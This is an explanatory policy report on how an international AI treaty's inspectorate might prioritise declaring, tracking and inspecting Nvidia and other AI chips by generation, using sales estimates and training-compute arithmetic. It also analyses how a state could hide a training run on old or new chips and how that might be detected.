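# Which generations of AI chips a treaty should inspect, track and declare first

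## The choice between the newest chips and the whole stock

Developers train large AI models for weeks or months on specialised chips, often thousands at once. Anyone can copy a trained model without leaving a trace, but the chips are expensive physical objects that come from a small number of factories. Most proposals for a treaty limiting AI training therefore work by controlling the chips. An inspectorate would have to learn where the chips are and what their owners do with them, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear material. It would face millions of chips from several generations with a limited staff and budget, so someone would have to decide which to check first. The newest chips do the most computation per chip, and many of the older ones were sold before anyone kept records for this purpose.

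No treaty of this kind is in force. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the verification measures in eight sources, all eight of which were still proposals as of July 2026. The most detailed draft text among them is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California. The paper concedes that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. So there is no record of how an AI inspectorate spent its time or whether it caught anyone. The evidence is indirect and comes from sales data, the proposals themselves, United States export law (which already separates chips by performance), mathematical models, and the practice of nuclear and chemical inspectors under older treaties.

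### Chips, generations and a common unit

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the industry, lists Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium as examples in *What you need to know about AI chips*. A generation is a family of accelerators that share one design. Nvidia's recent generations, from oldest to newest, are Ampere (the A100), Hopper (the H100), Blackwell (the B200) and Rubin. Epoch AI reports that Rubin has only recently begun to ship.

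AI chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Scher and colleagues define the unit as 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) instead compares peak rates at 8 bits or more, which makes about one and a half of Amazon's Trainium2 chips equal to one H100. By January 2026, the world's cumulative stock had passed 15 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

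The H100-equivalent measures peak arithmetic but ignores memory and the speed at which chips exchange data, which can matter as much. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A stock of new chips can therefore be more useful for some purposes than its total in H100-equivalents suggests.

### How long a training run takes

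The time a training run needs follows from one formula:

T = C / (N × R × U)

Here T is the time in seconds, C the number of operations the training requires, N the number of chips, R the peak rate of each chip in operations per second, and U the utilisation, the fraction of that peak the chips achieve. Utilisation stays below 1 because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an early and detailed design for monitoring AI training, Shavit (2023) rearranges the same relation to find the smallest number of chips a violator could use. He sets U to 1, so a real violator would need more.

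A developer with 90 days would need about 3,250 H100s to complete a run of 10^25 operations, assuming 40 percent utilisation. The same run would need about 10,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips, for which You and colleagues give a commonly quoted rate of 320 trillion operations per second. It would need about 4,000 of the 910B's successor, the 910C, which is usually quoted at 800 trillion. With time and utilisation held equal, the number of chips needed is inversely proportional to their peak rate, so one H100 replaces about three 910Bs, and one Trainium2 replaces about four of Amazon's first Trainium chips.

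The formula does not depend on a chip's age as such. Old chips are slow, but a violator can make up for that by using more of them or running them for longer. Using more chips makes the operation larger, with more racks to power and cool and more hardware to acquire without anyone noticing.

How much relying on older chips hinders a violator depends on where the treaty sets its limit, and the proposals differ by a factor of a thousand. Koopmanschap and Barten list outright bans on training that begin anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. At the low end, on the same assumptions, 325 H100s or about 1,000 910Bs are enough, and a thousand old chips would not be hard to assemble. At the high end, the violator needs a million 910Bs, while You et al. estimate that Huawei made around 600,000 in 2024 and 2025 combined. Given a full year instead of 90 days, however, about 250,000 would suffice,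 so old chips could still matter even at this limit. The limit may also have to fall over time. Scher et al. cite a historical trend in which better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year.

### Declaring, tracking and inspecting

An inspectorate can do three rather different things about a chip, and they differ a great deal in cost.

A declaration is a report by a state, or by a company through its state, that certain chips are in a certain place. It requires almost nothing from the inspectorate, but is only as reliable as the checks behind it. Tracking means following a chip from the factory through packaging and sale to its owner, and recording every later transfer. Shavit proposes a directory that ties each chip's unique number to an owner. Under this proposal, if chips vanish on the way to a buyer, whoever held them last is responsible,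 and once chips are sold, their owners must report resales and damage.

Inspection means that a person examines the chip. In Shavit's design, the inspector first matches the serial number to confirm that the owner has not secretly sold the chip, then reads a log of its recent activity and looks for signs of tampering. The inspector can travel to the data centre, or the owner can send the chip to a neutral site, which a security-conscious owner may prefer.

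Physical inspection is slow. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as deployable today but names its labour cost as the obstacle to doing it at scale. Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could catch a training run of 10^25 operations anywhere in the world, within 30 days of its end, with 90 percent probability. That is fairly encouraging, since the IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021. But the estimate assumes ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, and a thousand chips checked per inspector per year. It also assumes that every chip appears in the directory and keeps the log.

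The last assumption affects the choice between generations. Shavit wrote in 2023 that owners already held hundreds of thousands of AI chips, that many lacked the security features his scheme requires, and that governments might be unable to locate some of them. If a chip keeps no log, an inspector can confirm that it is present but not what it computed last month, so an hour spent inspecting it reveals less than an hour spent on a chip that keeps one.

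### Three ways to divide the effort

If the inspectorate knows what chips a state holds but can examine only some of them, three simple policies cover most of its options.

Under a newest-first policy, inspectors start with the latest generation and check older ones only if time remains. The argument for it is that each check covers the most computing power and the latest chips soon make up much of the total. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Shavit expects older chips to lose importance gradually as hardware improves.

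Under equal effort per chip, inspectors sample every generation at the same rate. If they check one Blackwell chip in a hundred, they also check one Ampere chip in a hundred. This spares inspectors from guessing which chips a violator would choose, because chips of every generation are equally likely to escape notice. Scher and colleagues give a related reason to monitor old chips at all, arguing that the danger comes from the "absolute number of unmonitored chips", which does not shrink when many new chips are made.

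The remaining policy divides effort in proportion to computing power, so a generation that accounts for half of a state's H100-equivalents receives half of the checks. The best argument for it is that the treaty limits computation, so inspectors should divide their time on the same basis. The shares also adjust automatically when sales shift from one generation to the next.

Huawei's two models show how much these policies differ. According to estimates by You and colleagues, which carry considerable uncertainty, Huawei produced about 600,000 of the 910B and 650,000 of the 910C over 2024 and 2025, equivalent to roughly 210,000 and 500,000 H100s. If an inspectorate has 1,000 checks of equal cost, a newest-first policy spends all of them on the 910C. Equal effort per chip gives 480 to the 910B and 520 to the 910C, while effort in proportion to computing power gives them about 300 and 700. Equal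 effort per chip therefore gives the older model more than twice as many checks per unit of computing power as the newer one. Whether that is a waste or a sensible precaution depends on which chips a violator is likely to use.

### Chips on the list and chips off it

Every one of these divisions assumes a list of chips to divide, which is a large assumption. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, distinguishes verifying that declared (self-reported) uses of computing power comply with the rules from verifying that there are no undeclared uses. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) draws a similar line between forbidden training runs at known sites and data centres that should not exist. The two tasks to divide effort between are therefore checking that declared chips are where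 they should be and finding chips that nobody declared.

Inspectors can check a state's declared chips by sampling a small number of them. If the state has secretly moved one in twenty of those chips to another site, inspectors who ask to see 45 chips, chosen at random by serial number, have a 90 percent chance of asking for at least one that is gone (1 − 0.95^45). That chance is nearly the same whether the state declared ten thousand chips or a million.

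None of this helps with undeclared chips, because inspectors choose which chips to check from the declared list. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) says that checks on what chips are doing also work only on monitored chips, so they cannot rule out research in a secret cluster. Even a cluster too small for a full training run could be useful, because its owners could test forbidden methods there and do the heavy computation later on declared machines.

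To find undeclared chips, an inspectorate must rely on satellite images, electricity records, customs data, sales records and informants. Koopmanschap and Barten examine how well these methods work as facilities get smaller. Satellites reliably identify data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, because their cooling equipment is unusual for buildings of that size. At 1,000 H100-equivalents the cooling resembles that of a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 fit inside a 12-metre shipping container. The 10,000 figure rests on a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may well do better. But by the training-time formula, 3,250 H100s, about a third of that number, could finish a run of 10^25 operations in 90 days. The detection figures also assume that the owner is not trying to hide the facility. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule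 out secret facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Sales records narrow the gap somewhat. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. However, Epoch AI had located the facilities for only 15 percent of the total, though it looked only for large sites.

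A hidden cluster of newer chips is harder to spot from outside because it needs a smaller building for the same computing power. But older chips are easier to acquire unobserved, and Wasil and colleagues list using them as one way to evade customs monitoring. An inspectorate might reasonably start with the newest chips when it checks declarations and with the oldest when it searches for undeclared chips.

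Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if a treaty controlled every new chip from the factory onward, the search for hidden capacity would be necessary only when the agreement began, because no new chips could join the hidden stock afterwards. Apart from stolen or smuggled chips, any undeclared chip would then date from before the treaty. How much computing power could be hidden depends on how many chips of each generation manufacturers had sold by then.

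## Nvidia chips sold since 2022, by generation

The most complete public count of AI chips is the sales dataset that You and colleagues maintain at Epoch AI. Its edition of 28 January 2026 estimates Nvidia's sales of each main AI chip, quarter by quarter, from early 2022 to late October 2025. Nvidia's chips account for over 60 percent of the computing power in the dataset. Adding up the quarters by generation gives this stock:

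| Generation | Models | Chips sold | H100-equivalents | Share of chips | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere | A100, A800 | 1.02 million | 0.32 million | 11% | 3% |
| Hopper | H100, H200, H800, H20 | 5.92 million | 4.65 million | 62% | 41% |
| Blackwell | B200, B300 | 2.54 million | 6.41 million | 27% | 56% |
| Total | | 9.47 million | 11.38 million | 100% | 100% |

An inspectorate that covered only Blackwell would reach 56 percent of the computing power and 27 percent of the chips. It would leave out about 5 million H100-equivalents, nearly all of them Hopper. By the training-time formula, that is about fifteen times what a developer needs to perform 10^27 operations, the most lenient of the proposed limits, in 90 days. Adding Hopper would raise coverage to 97 percent of the computing power but more than triple the number of chips the inspectorate has to cover.

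### From revenue to chips

Nvidia reports how much it earns from AI processors each quarter but not how many of each model it sells, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers. It takes the revenue of Nvidia's "Compute" line, subtracts a few percent for software and cloud services, and divides the rest among the models, mostly based on what Nvidia's executives told investors about the mix. It then divides each model's revenue by an estimated average price, such as $33,000 to $42,000 for a B200 or $10,000 to $15,000 for an A100.

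In the quarter that ended in January 2025, for example, Nvidia earned about $11 billion from Blackwell, or roughly 300,000 chips at $37,000 each. The quarter began in late October. Epoch converts sales to calendar quarters by spreading them evenly over time, which puts a little over two thirds of these chips in 2024. The dataset lists 201,000 B200s for the last three months of 2024, which is close to this estimate.

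The estimate is weakest on prices and on the split between models. Nvidia also sells some chips inside complete servers, which inflates the revenue per chip. One good check is a disclosure by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips by October 2025, not counting China. His slide gave 6 million for Blackwell because he counted the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately. Epoch AI estimates 4.3 million Hopper and 2.54 million Blackwell chips, so its Blackwell count is about 15 percent lower than his. It may have assigned some revenue to the wrong generation, or set its Blackwell prices slightly too high. With Huang's counts, Blackwell would make up about 62 percent of the computing power, and other generations would account for 4.7 million H100-equivalents.

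Epoch AI gives 90 percent confidence intervals where it can. Across all makers, most extend by a factor of about 1.5 on either side of the central figure. Nvidia's are often narrower. For the first quarter of 2025, for example, the dataset has 521,000 B200s, with a range of 444,000 to 609,000. Adding up the ends of these ranges exaggerates the uncertainty, because some errors cancel out, but it shows how far the result could move. Blackwell would have 48 percent of the computing power if every Blackwell figure were at the bottom of its range and every older one at the top, and 64 percent in the opposite case. Errors in opposite directions are quite plausible, since Nvidia's total revenue is public and any dollar wrongly credited to one generation is missing from another. Over the same ranges, the stock outside Blackwell runs from about 4.2 million to 5.9 million H100-equivalents.

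### Chips missing from the count, and chips that no longer work

The dataset begins in 2022, but Nvidia first shipped the A100 in June 2020. An older estimate by Epoch AI helps fill the gap. It divides Nvidia's revenue among chip types using the mix of chips in known computing clusters, which cover about a fifth of the spending. It estimates that all Ampere chips in use at the end of 2021 had a combined speed of 2.2 × 10^20 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. An A100 performs 312 trillion per second, so this equals about 700,000 A100s, or 220,000 H100-equivalents. Adding them to the table would bring Ampere to 1.7 million chips.

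That total is uncertain because the two estimates differ for the years they both cover. The older one peaks in 2024 at 8.9 × 10^20 operations per second, equal to almost 2.9 million A100s. The Ampere stock could therefore be from about 1 million to 3 million chips. Even the highest figure would be only about 8 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's three generations. But with an uncertainty of nearly 2 million chips, an inspectorate could not tell from sales data whether a state had declared all of its Ampere chips.

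The dataset also doesn't subtract chips that have failed or been scrapped. The older Epoch AI estimate did, based on an assumed average life of five years with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. Five years is a midpoint between two very different failure records. In one cluster, 18,688 older Nvidia chips averaged 2.9 years between failures. During the training of the language model Llama 3.1, the failure rate among 16,384 H100s implied about nine years between failures. Many of these failures were probably repairable, so real lifetimes may be longer.

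On the five-year assumption, about 110,000 of the Ampere chips in the table would have failed by October 2025. A state could hide working chips by reporting them as scrap. Those 110,000 chips have about as much computing power as 35,000 H100s, roughly ten times the number needed for a run of 10^25 operations in 90 days. Inspectors would probably have to ask for a dead chip's remains, or at least proof of its destruction, before removing it from the list.

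The dataset also counts chips when they reach the buyer, which may be months before anyone switches them on. Across all makers, Epoch AI estimates that buyers had acquired about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and had about 16 million running, assuming installation takes one quarter. Chips in a warehouse draw no power and give off no heat, so neither satellite images nor electricity records would reveal them. The dataset also excludes unsold chips. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report of about 700,000 H200s in inventory at the start of 2026.

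Epoch AI does not count gaming cards, and it sets sales of the L40, a weaker data-centre chip, to zero because it lacks information about them. Neither omission is likely to change the shares much.

### How the number format changes the conversion

The value of a chip in H100-equivalents depends on the arithmetic used for the comparison. Computers store each number in a fixed number of bits, and fewer bits mean less precision, as Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* explains. Fewer bits also mean more speed: halving them usually doubles a chip's peak rate. Epoch AI compares chips at 8 bits because it understands that major AI companies now widely use 8-bit formats, both to train models and to run them. Sorted by speed instead of generation, Nvidia's chips look like this:

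| Models | Peak 8-bit rate (trillion operations per second) | H100-equivalents per chip | Chips sold | H100-equivalents in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 0.15 | 1.50 million | 0.22 million |
| A100, A800 | 624 | 0.32 | 1.02 million | 0.32 million |
| H100, H200, H800 | 1,979 | 1 | 4.42 million | 4.42 million |
| B200, B300 | about 5,000 | 2.53 | 2.54 million | 6.41 million |

The H20 is a Hopper chip that Nvidia slowed down heavily to sell in China under United States export rules. Those rules measure a chip by its total processing performance, which is its peak rate multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H20 scores 2,368, which divided by 8 bits is 296 trillion operations per second, or 15% of the H100's 1,979 trillion. Both rates halve at 16 bits, so the ratio is the same in the two formats that developers commonly use for training. A training run of 10^25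 operations in 90 days would need about 21,700 H20s instead of 3,250 H100s.

Sorting by generation is misleading here because the H20 has a newer design than the A100 but less than half its speed. A treaty that prioritized Hopper over Ampere would send inspectors to 1.5 million H20s before any A100s. Together, the H20, A100 and A800 make up about a quarter of Nvidia's chips but less than 5 percent of their total computing power. If inspectors give some chips less attention, these three are better candidates than all pre-Blackwell chips. Exempting them completely would still be risky, because they add up to about 540,000 H100-equivalents.

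The unit ignores memory, so an H200 counts as exactly one H100-equivalent even though it has 76 percent more memory than an H100, according to Epoch AI. It also ignores software, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes as critical to a chip's performance.

The comparison among Nvidia's generations is nearly the same at 8 bits as at 16, with a partial exception for the A100. The A100's 8-bit rate applies to integers, but developers usually train with floating-point numbers, which can represent fractions and a much wider range of values. A developer who trains in 8-bit floating point on H100s would have to use 16 bits on A100s. An A100 would then count as only 0.16 of an H100, half the value in the table.

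Comparing chips at 4 bits raises Blackwell's share of Nvidia's computing power from 56 to 75 percent. Blackwell chips support 4-bit floating-point arithmetic, while Hopper chips have to do such work at their 8-bit rate. A B200 therefore counts for about 5 H100s. The B300 matches the B200 at 8 bits but is 1.5 times as fast at 4 bits, according to IT-Online's *Blackwell Ultra delivers better performance, cost savings* (2026), so it counts for about 7.6 H100s.

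The stock outside Blackwell is still 5 million H100-equivalents, because the older chips are as fast as before. The choice of format can make a newest-first policy look much better without reducing what a violator could do with the chips the policy leaves out.

The same caution applies to measures based on running models. The Russian technology site ixbt.com, in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), reports an Epoch AI index of how many requests a chip can serve at once when it runs AI agents with long inputs. By mid-2026, Blackwell had 73 percent of the world's capacity on this index but 50 percent of the world's peak 8-bit computing power. The index is theoretical, and in a test with the model Kimi K3, the B300 in its most common server configuration reached about half the calculated throughput. The index would be relevant to a treaty that also limited the running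 of models, but peak arithmetic at 8 or 16 bits is the better guide for limits on training.

### Other makers and later totals

The January edition also estimates totals for other companies: 3.1 million H100-equivalents for Google (to early November 2025), 1.9 million for Amazon and 0.7 million for Huawei (both to the end of the year), and 1.0 million for AMD (to the end of September). The Amazon figure was much too high. Epoch AI had estimated 2.5 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from evidence that included satellite images of data centres and analysts' reports. In February 2026, Amazon announced that it had 1.4 million, which cuts its total to about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. The correction suggests how far off such estimates can be when a company builds chips for its own use and there are no sales to work from.

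After the correction, chips from the four other makers account for about a third of the five makers' total computing power, and Blackwell's share of that total falls to about 37 percent. A policy of inspecting the newest chips first would have to include Google's latest processors, among others, to cover half of the total.

The stock has grown considerably since October 2025. Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*, but the snapshot includes only the first 0.7 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google's own chips had reached almost 4 million by the end of the year. Published world totals for around that time vary from 17.1 million, in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), to 20 million, Epoch AI's current figure for the end of 2025.

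The January edition gives a total of between 12 and 13 million H100-equivalents for mid-2025, and a 2.6-fold increase over the following year implies somewhat more than 30 million by mid-2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped another 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026.

The October 2025 snapshot is still the better base for worked examples, because its Nvidia figures all come from one edition and one method, and the later totals do not separate Nvidia's older models. Its totals are now far too low, but its figure of 5 million H100-equivalents outside Blackwell should go out of date more slowly, since Nvidia was selling few Hopper chips by then. The H200s in inventory could still add to that figure.

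## One hidden training run built from old or from new chips

Suppose a state wants to carry out a secret training run of 10^26 operations in six months, with its chips working at 40 percent of their peak rate. Such a run would break the stricter of the proposed limits but not the most lenient. The state could use A100s, H100s or B200s, and the training-time formula gives the number of each:

| | A100 | H100 or H200 | B200 |
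|---|---|---|---|
| Chips needed | 51,000 | 16,000 | 6,300 |
| Power rating of one chip | 400 W | 700 W | 1,000–1,200 W |
| Power of the chips alone | 20 MW | 11 MW | 6–8 MW |
| Power with servers and network | 29–44 MW | 16–24 MW | 9–16 MW |
| Share of that generation's chips sold since 2022 | 5% | 0.36% | 0.25% |

The power ratings are the usual ones for Nvidia's server versions, and the B200's depends on how the server cools it. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 70 megawatts by themselves and about 150 megawatts with their servers and network, or 2.1 times as much. Koopmanschap and Barten allow about one kilowatt per H100, which is 1.4 times the chip's rating. The fourth row applies both ratios to every generation, which is a rough method because servers differ. The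 last row excludes the slower H20 from the Hopper stock.

On these numbers, old chips look like a poor choice for a secret training run. A run on A100s would draw about three times as much power as one on B200s, and would use one in 20 of the A100s in the sales data, compared with one in 400 of the Blackwell chips. The gap could be wider if a state trained in 8-bit floating point instead of the 16-bit arithmetic assumed in the table. It might then need as few as 8,000 H100s or 3,200 B200s, but it would still need 51,000 A100s, because they don't support that format. How much these disadvantages matter depends on whether anyone can see the site or count the chips.

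### Finding the site from outside

Epoch AI recognises AI data centres in satellite images by their cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations.

In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer published a program that tries to identify data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the program found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. One of the two smallest was a university cluster.

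Four sites are very few, since a program that could find half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about one time in sixteen. The sample also contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the size below which the program fails might be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the number of sites above 10 megawatts, and the perfect score there means little without it. A program that misses one large site in ten would still find ten out of ten about a third of the time. False alarms matter too, because if inspectors searched a million buildings with such a program and it wrongly flagged one in a thousand, they would have to investigate a thousand innocent sites.

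A better reason to take the 10-megawatt line seriously is the change in cooling equipment at about that size. Koopmanschap and Barten's building and power statistics show how common each signal is:

| Size of site | Cooling visible from above | How common that cooling is on US commercial buildings | What else draws similar power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents, about 10 MW | Tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Cooling towers: 43% of buildings above 18,500 m², 3% of the rest | An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide, plus cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills |
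| 1,000 H100-equivalents, about 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or a pad | Central chillers: 3% of buildings, 19% of floor space | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres, plus large hospitals, hotels and cold stores |
| 100 H100-equivalents, about 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43% of buildings, 58% of floor space | 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, plus ordinary commercial customers in the millions |

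Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts, and a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents covers only about 2,000 square metres. The building statistics are better evidence that the signal is lost between 1,000 and 100 H100-equivalents than that it is lost between 10,000 and 1,000. Only 3 percent of commercial buildings have central chillers, and the same share of small and mid-sized ones have cooling towers. Analysts might therefore still get a useful shortlist at 1 megawatt, though they could not tell from the chillers which buildings held computers.

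The A100 version of the run, at 29 to 44 megawatts, is well above the 10-megawatt line, and so is the H100 version. The B200 version is close to the line and would probably fall below it with 8-bit training. Measuring in H100-equivalents hides this difference, because all three clusters come to about 16,000. A site kept just under 10 megawatts could hold roughly 4,000 to 5,500 H100-equivalents of A100s, but 10,000 to 18,000 of B200s.

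Floor space is less revealing. If it grows in proportion to power, and the servers draw the least power that Koopmanschap and Barten allow for, the A100 version needs around 6,000 square metres and the B200 version around 2,000, both less than a football pitch.

Wasil and colleagues think infrared images are particularly promising for finding concealed data centres, because computing hardware gives off so much heat. The public evidence comes mostly from much larger sites. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes an image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. The satellite company did not name the site, but the town's best-known mine draws 700 megawatts, about sixteen times the upper estimate for the A100 cluster.

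Electricity records would show a high, flat load day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use less at night. But inspectors need the utility's cooperation to see these records, and a site that generates its own power does not appear in them. Monitoring network traffic helps little, since the chips in a training cluster exchange data mainly with each other and the outside connection can carry little traffic. Sensors that pick up vibration from fans and compressors have to stand near the building, so inspectors can use them to confirm a suspicion about a site but not to search a whole country.

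A state trying to hide a site would weaken most of these signals further. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests that a state could keep unreported chips inside a declared data centre, either among the declared servers or in rooms that supposedly contain none. The extra cooling would look from outside like part of a legitimate facility. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors visit data centres during construction to check for hidden rooms.

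A state could also divide a run among several sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that advances in distributed training may let groups of perhaps 5,000 chips carry out a large run together. Partly for this reason, they trust chip tracking more than the search for secret data centres. Old chips would still be a handicap, because the A100 version would need about three times as many sites of a given power as the B200 version. But each site would be less conspicuous, because no single site would draw the full 29 to 44 megawatts.

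### Keeping 51,000 old chips running

A violator also has to get the cluster working, which is harder with more chips. Teague and colleagues describe a reference design that connects 8,192 chips through a first layer of 256 switches, which are joined by another 36 switches. At the same ratio of chips to first-layer switches, the A100 version needs about 1,600 switches in that layer and the B200 version about 200. Technicians have to reseat and clean many of the optical connections by hand, so a larger network also needs more staff, who might reveal the project.

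Runs on more chips are also interrupted more often. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, almost exactly the number in this example, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one about every three hours. At the same rate per chip, 51,000 A100s would stop about once per hour of work, and 6,300 B200s about once every eight hours. If each stop lasted ten minutes, the A100 run would take seven months instead of six, while the B200 run would lose only a few days. The real difference might be smaller, because a B200 is more complicated than an H100 and may well fail more often.

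If A100s last five years on average, as Epoch AI assumed in its older estimate, about 5,000 of them would fail permanently during the run, and more would fail if the chips were already close to that age. The state would need spares, so the share of the A100 stock it has to divert would rise to about 5.5 percent.

The A100 cluster has more than enough memory to hold the model. By a common rule of thumb, a training run of 10^26 operations would produce a model with about 900 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The parameters and the running values that training keeps for them take up about 15 terabytes. The A100 cluster has about 2,000 terabytes of memory, even with the smaller, 40-gigabyte version of the chip, and the B200 cluster has about 1,100. But each A100 holds a smaller piece of the model, so the chips have to exchange data more often and spend more time waiting.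 If this lowered utilisation from 40 to 30 percent, the state would need 68,000 A100s, or 6.6 percent of the number sold since 2022.

The cost of electricity would not stop anyone either. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour and the upper power estimate, six months of electricity would cost about $19 million for the A100 version and about $7 million for the B200 version. The chips cost far more. At the average prices Epoch AI uses for its sales estimates, the A100s would have cost $500 million to $760 million new, and the B200s $210 million to $270 million. A state that starts from nothing would therefore choose the newer chips if it could get them. A state that already owns enough A100s may find the extra power and repairs tolerable.

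### Where the chips would come from

The run requires 5 percent of the A100s in the sales data but only 0.25 percent of the Blackwell chips. The best argument for using old chips is that nobody may know who has them, but A100s are the easier source only if the state can hide a share of them about twenty times as large as the share of Blackwell chips it could hide. This ratio depends on the size of the old stock, which is uncertain. It falls to about twelve if there are 1.7 million A100s instead of 1 million, and to about seven if there are 3 million.

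These are shares of worldwide sales, and no state owns all the chips sold. A state with a tenth of each generation would have to conceal half of its A100s but only 2.5 percent of its Blackwell chips. If it had declared those chips, random checks would reveal the missing A100s far sooner than the missing Blackwell chips.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects that the United States and China could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips if they cooperated, partly by using manufacturers' customer records. If 1.5 percent of each generation remained missing, about 15,000 A100s would be unaccounted for, less than a third of the number the run needs. The missing chips would also include 66,000 H100s and H200s, four times the number needed, and 38,000 Blackwell chips, six times the number needed.

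The group also considered a Chinese effort that began diverting chips a year before an agreement. A passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* estimates, with 80 percent confidence, that this effort would divert 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power before the United States had unambiguous evidence. The run in this example needs about 0.14 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's chips in the October 2025 snapshot, which is near the bottom of that range. The estimates come from the group's model of a hypothetical agreement, and members of the group disagreed about some of the inputs.

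A hidden run would be more likely to use old chips than new ones if the records for old chips were much worse. That is plausible for A100s sold in 2020 or 2021, before the United States restricted exports of such chips to China. But many newer chips have gone missing too. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Even 290,000 would be enough for 18 runs like the one in this example.

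Most of the smuggled chips were recent. The individual cases listed by Epoch AI involve about 157,000 chips, of which fewer than 500 were A100s. Its model implies a higher number of A100s for 2024, but still under 30,000, which is too few for the run. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates about 280,000 smuggled chips. Roughly half of them, or about 140,000, would be Blackwell chips, which is 22 times the number the run requires.

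The smuggling estimate is uncertain because many of the cases are allegations that no court has tested, and the total depends heavily on a guess about how much smuggling goes unnoticed. But separate evidence from the Chinese market points to a similar scale. CNAS (2025), a think tank in Washington, found 132 online listings in China for export-controlled chips. The sellers' own stock figures implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. New chips, like old ones, can therefore lack good records. A manufacturer knows the first buyer of a new chip, but a smuggled chip has usually been passed on at least once after that.

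Old chips are probably a poor choice for a hidden training run of 10^26 operations. They need more power, more people and more repairs than new chips, and the state has to hide a much larger share of the stock. The exception is a state that already holds tens of thousands of uncounted A100s. Its cluster would be slower and more visible, but the state would not have to acquire any chips.

### A run a hundred times smaller

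The strictest proposed ban on training has a threshold of 10^24 operations. At that scale, the state needs a hundredth as many chips, or about 510 A100s, 160 H100s or 63 B200s. Including servers and network, the A100s draw about 0.29 to 0.44 megawatts, the H100s 0.16 to 0.24, and the B200s 0.09 to 0.16.

The A100 version still draws about three times as much power as the B200 version, but the difference no longer makes it easier to find. Even the upper estimate of the A100s' power draw is below that of the smallest site that Clymer's program missed. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, the B200s would fit into one or two shipping containers and the A100s into three to five. Both would use the kind of cooling equipment found on 43 percent of American commercial buildings, and their electricity use would be similar to that of a mid-sized business.

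The practical burdens shrink too. At the failure rate of the Llama 3 run, a run on 510 A100s would stop about once every four days, which a small team could handle. The chips would also be much easier to obtain. One Chinese vendor told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time, according to Epoch AI's review of the smuggling evidence. The state would need one in 2,000 of the A100s sold since 2022, or one in 40,000 of the Blackwell chips. The share is still twenty times as large for the old chips, but a state that could hide one Blackwell chip in 40,000 could quite possibly also hide one A100 in 2,000.

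A single site that runs for six months and stays under 10 megawatts could complete about 2 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 operations with A100s, and about 6 × 10^25 to 10^26 with B200s. A satellite search that works only above 10 megawatts would therefore miss both kinds of site for runs below 2 × 10^25 operations, and 10^24 is well below that, but it would detect both for runs above 10^26. The choice of chip generation affects the result of such a search only for runs between these two figures, which differ by a factor of about five.

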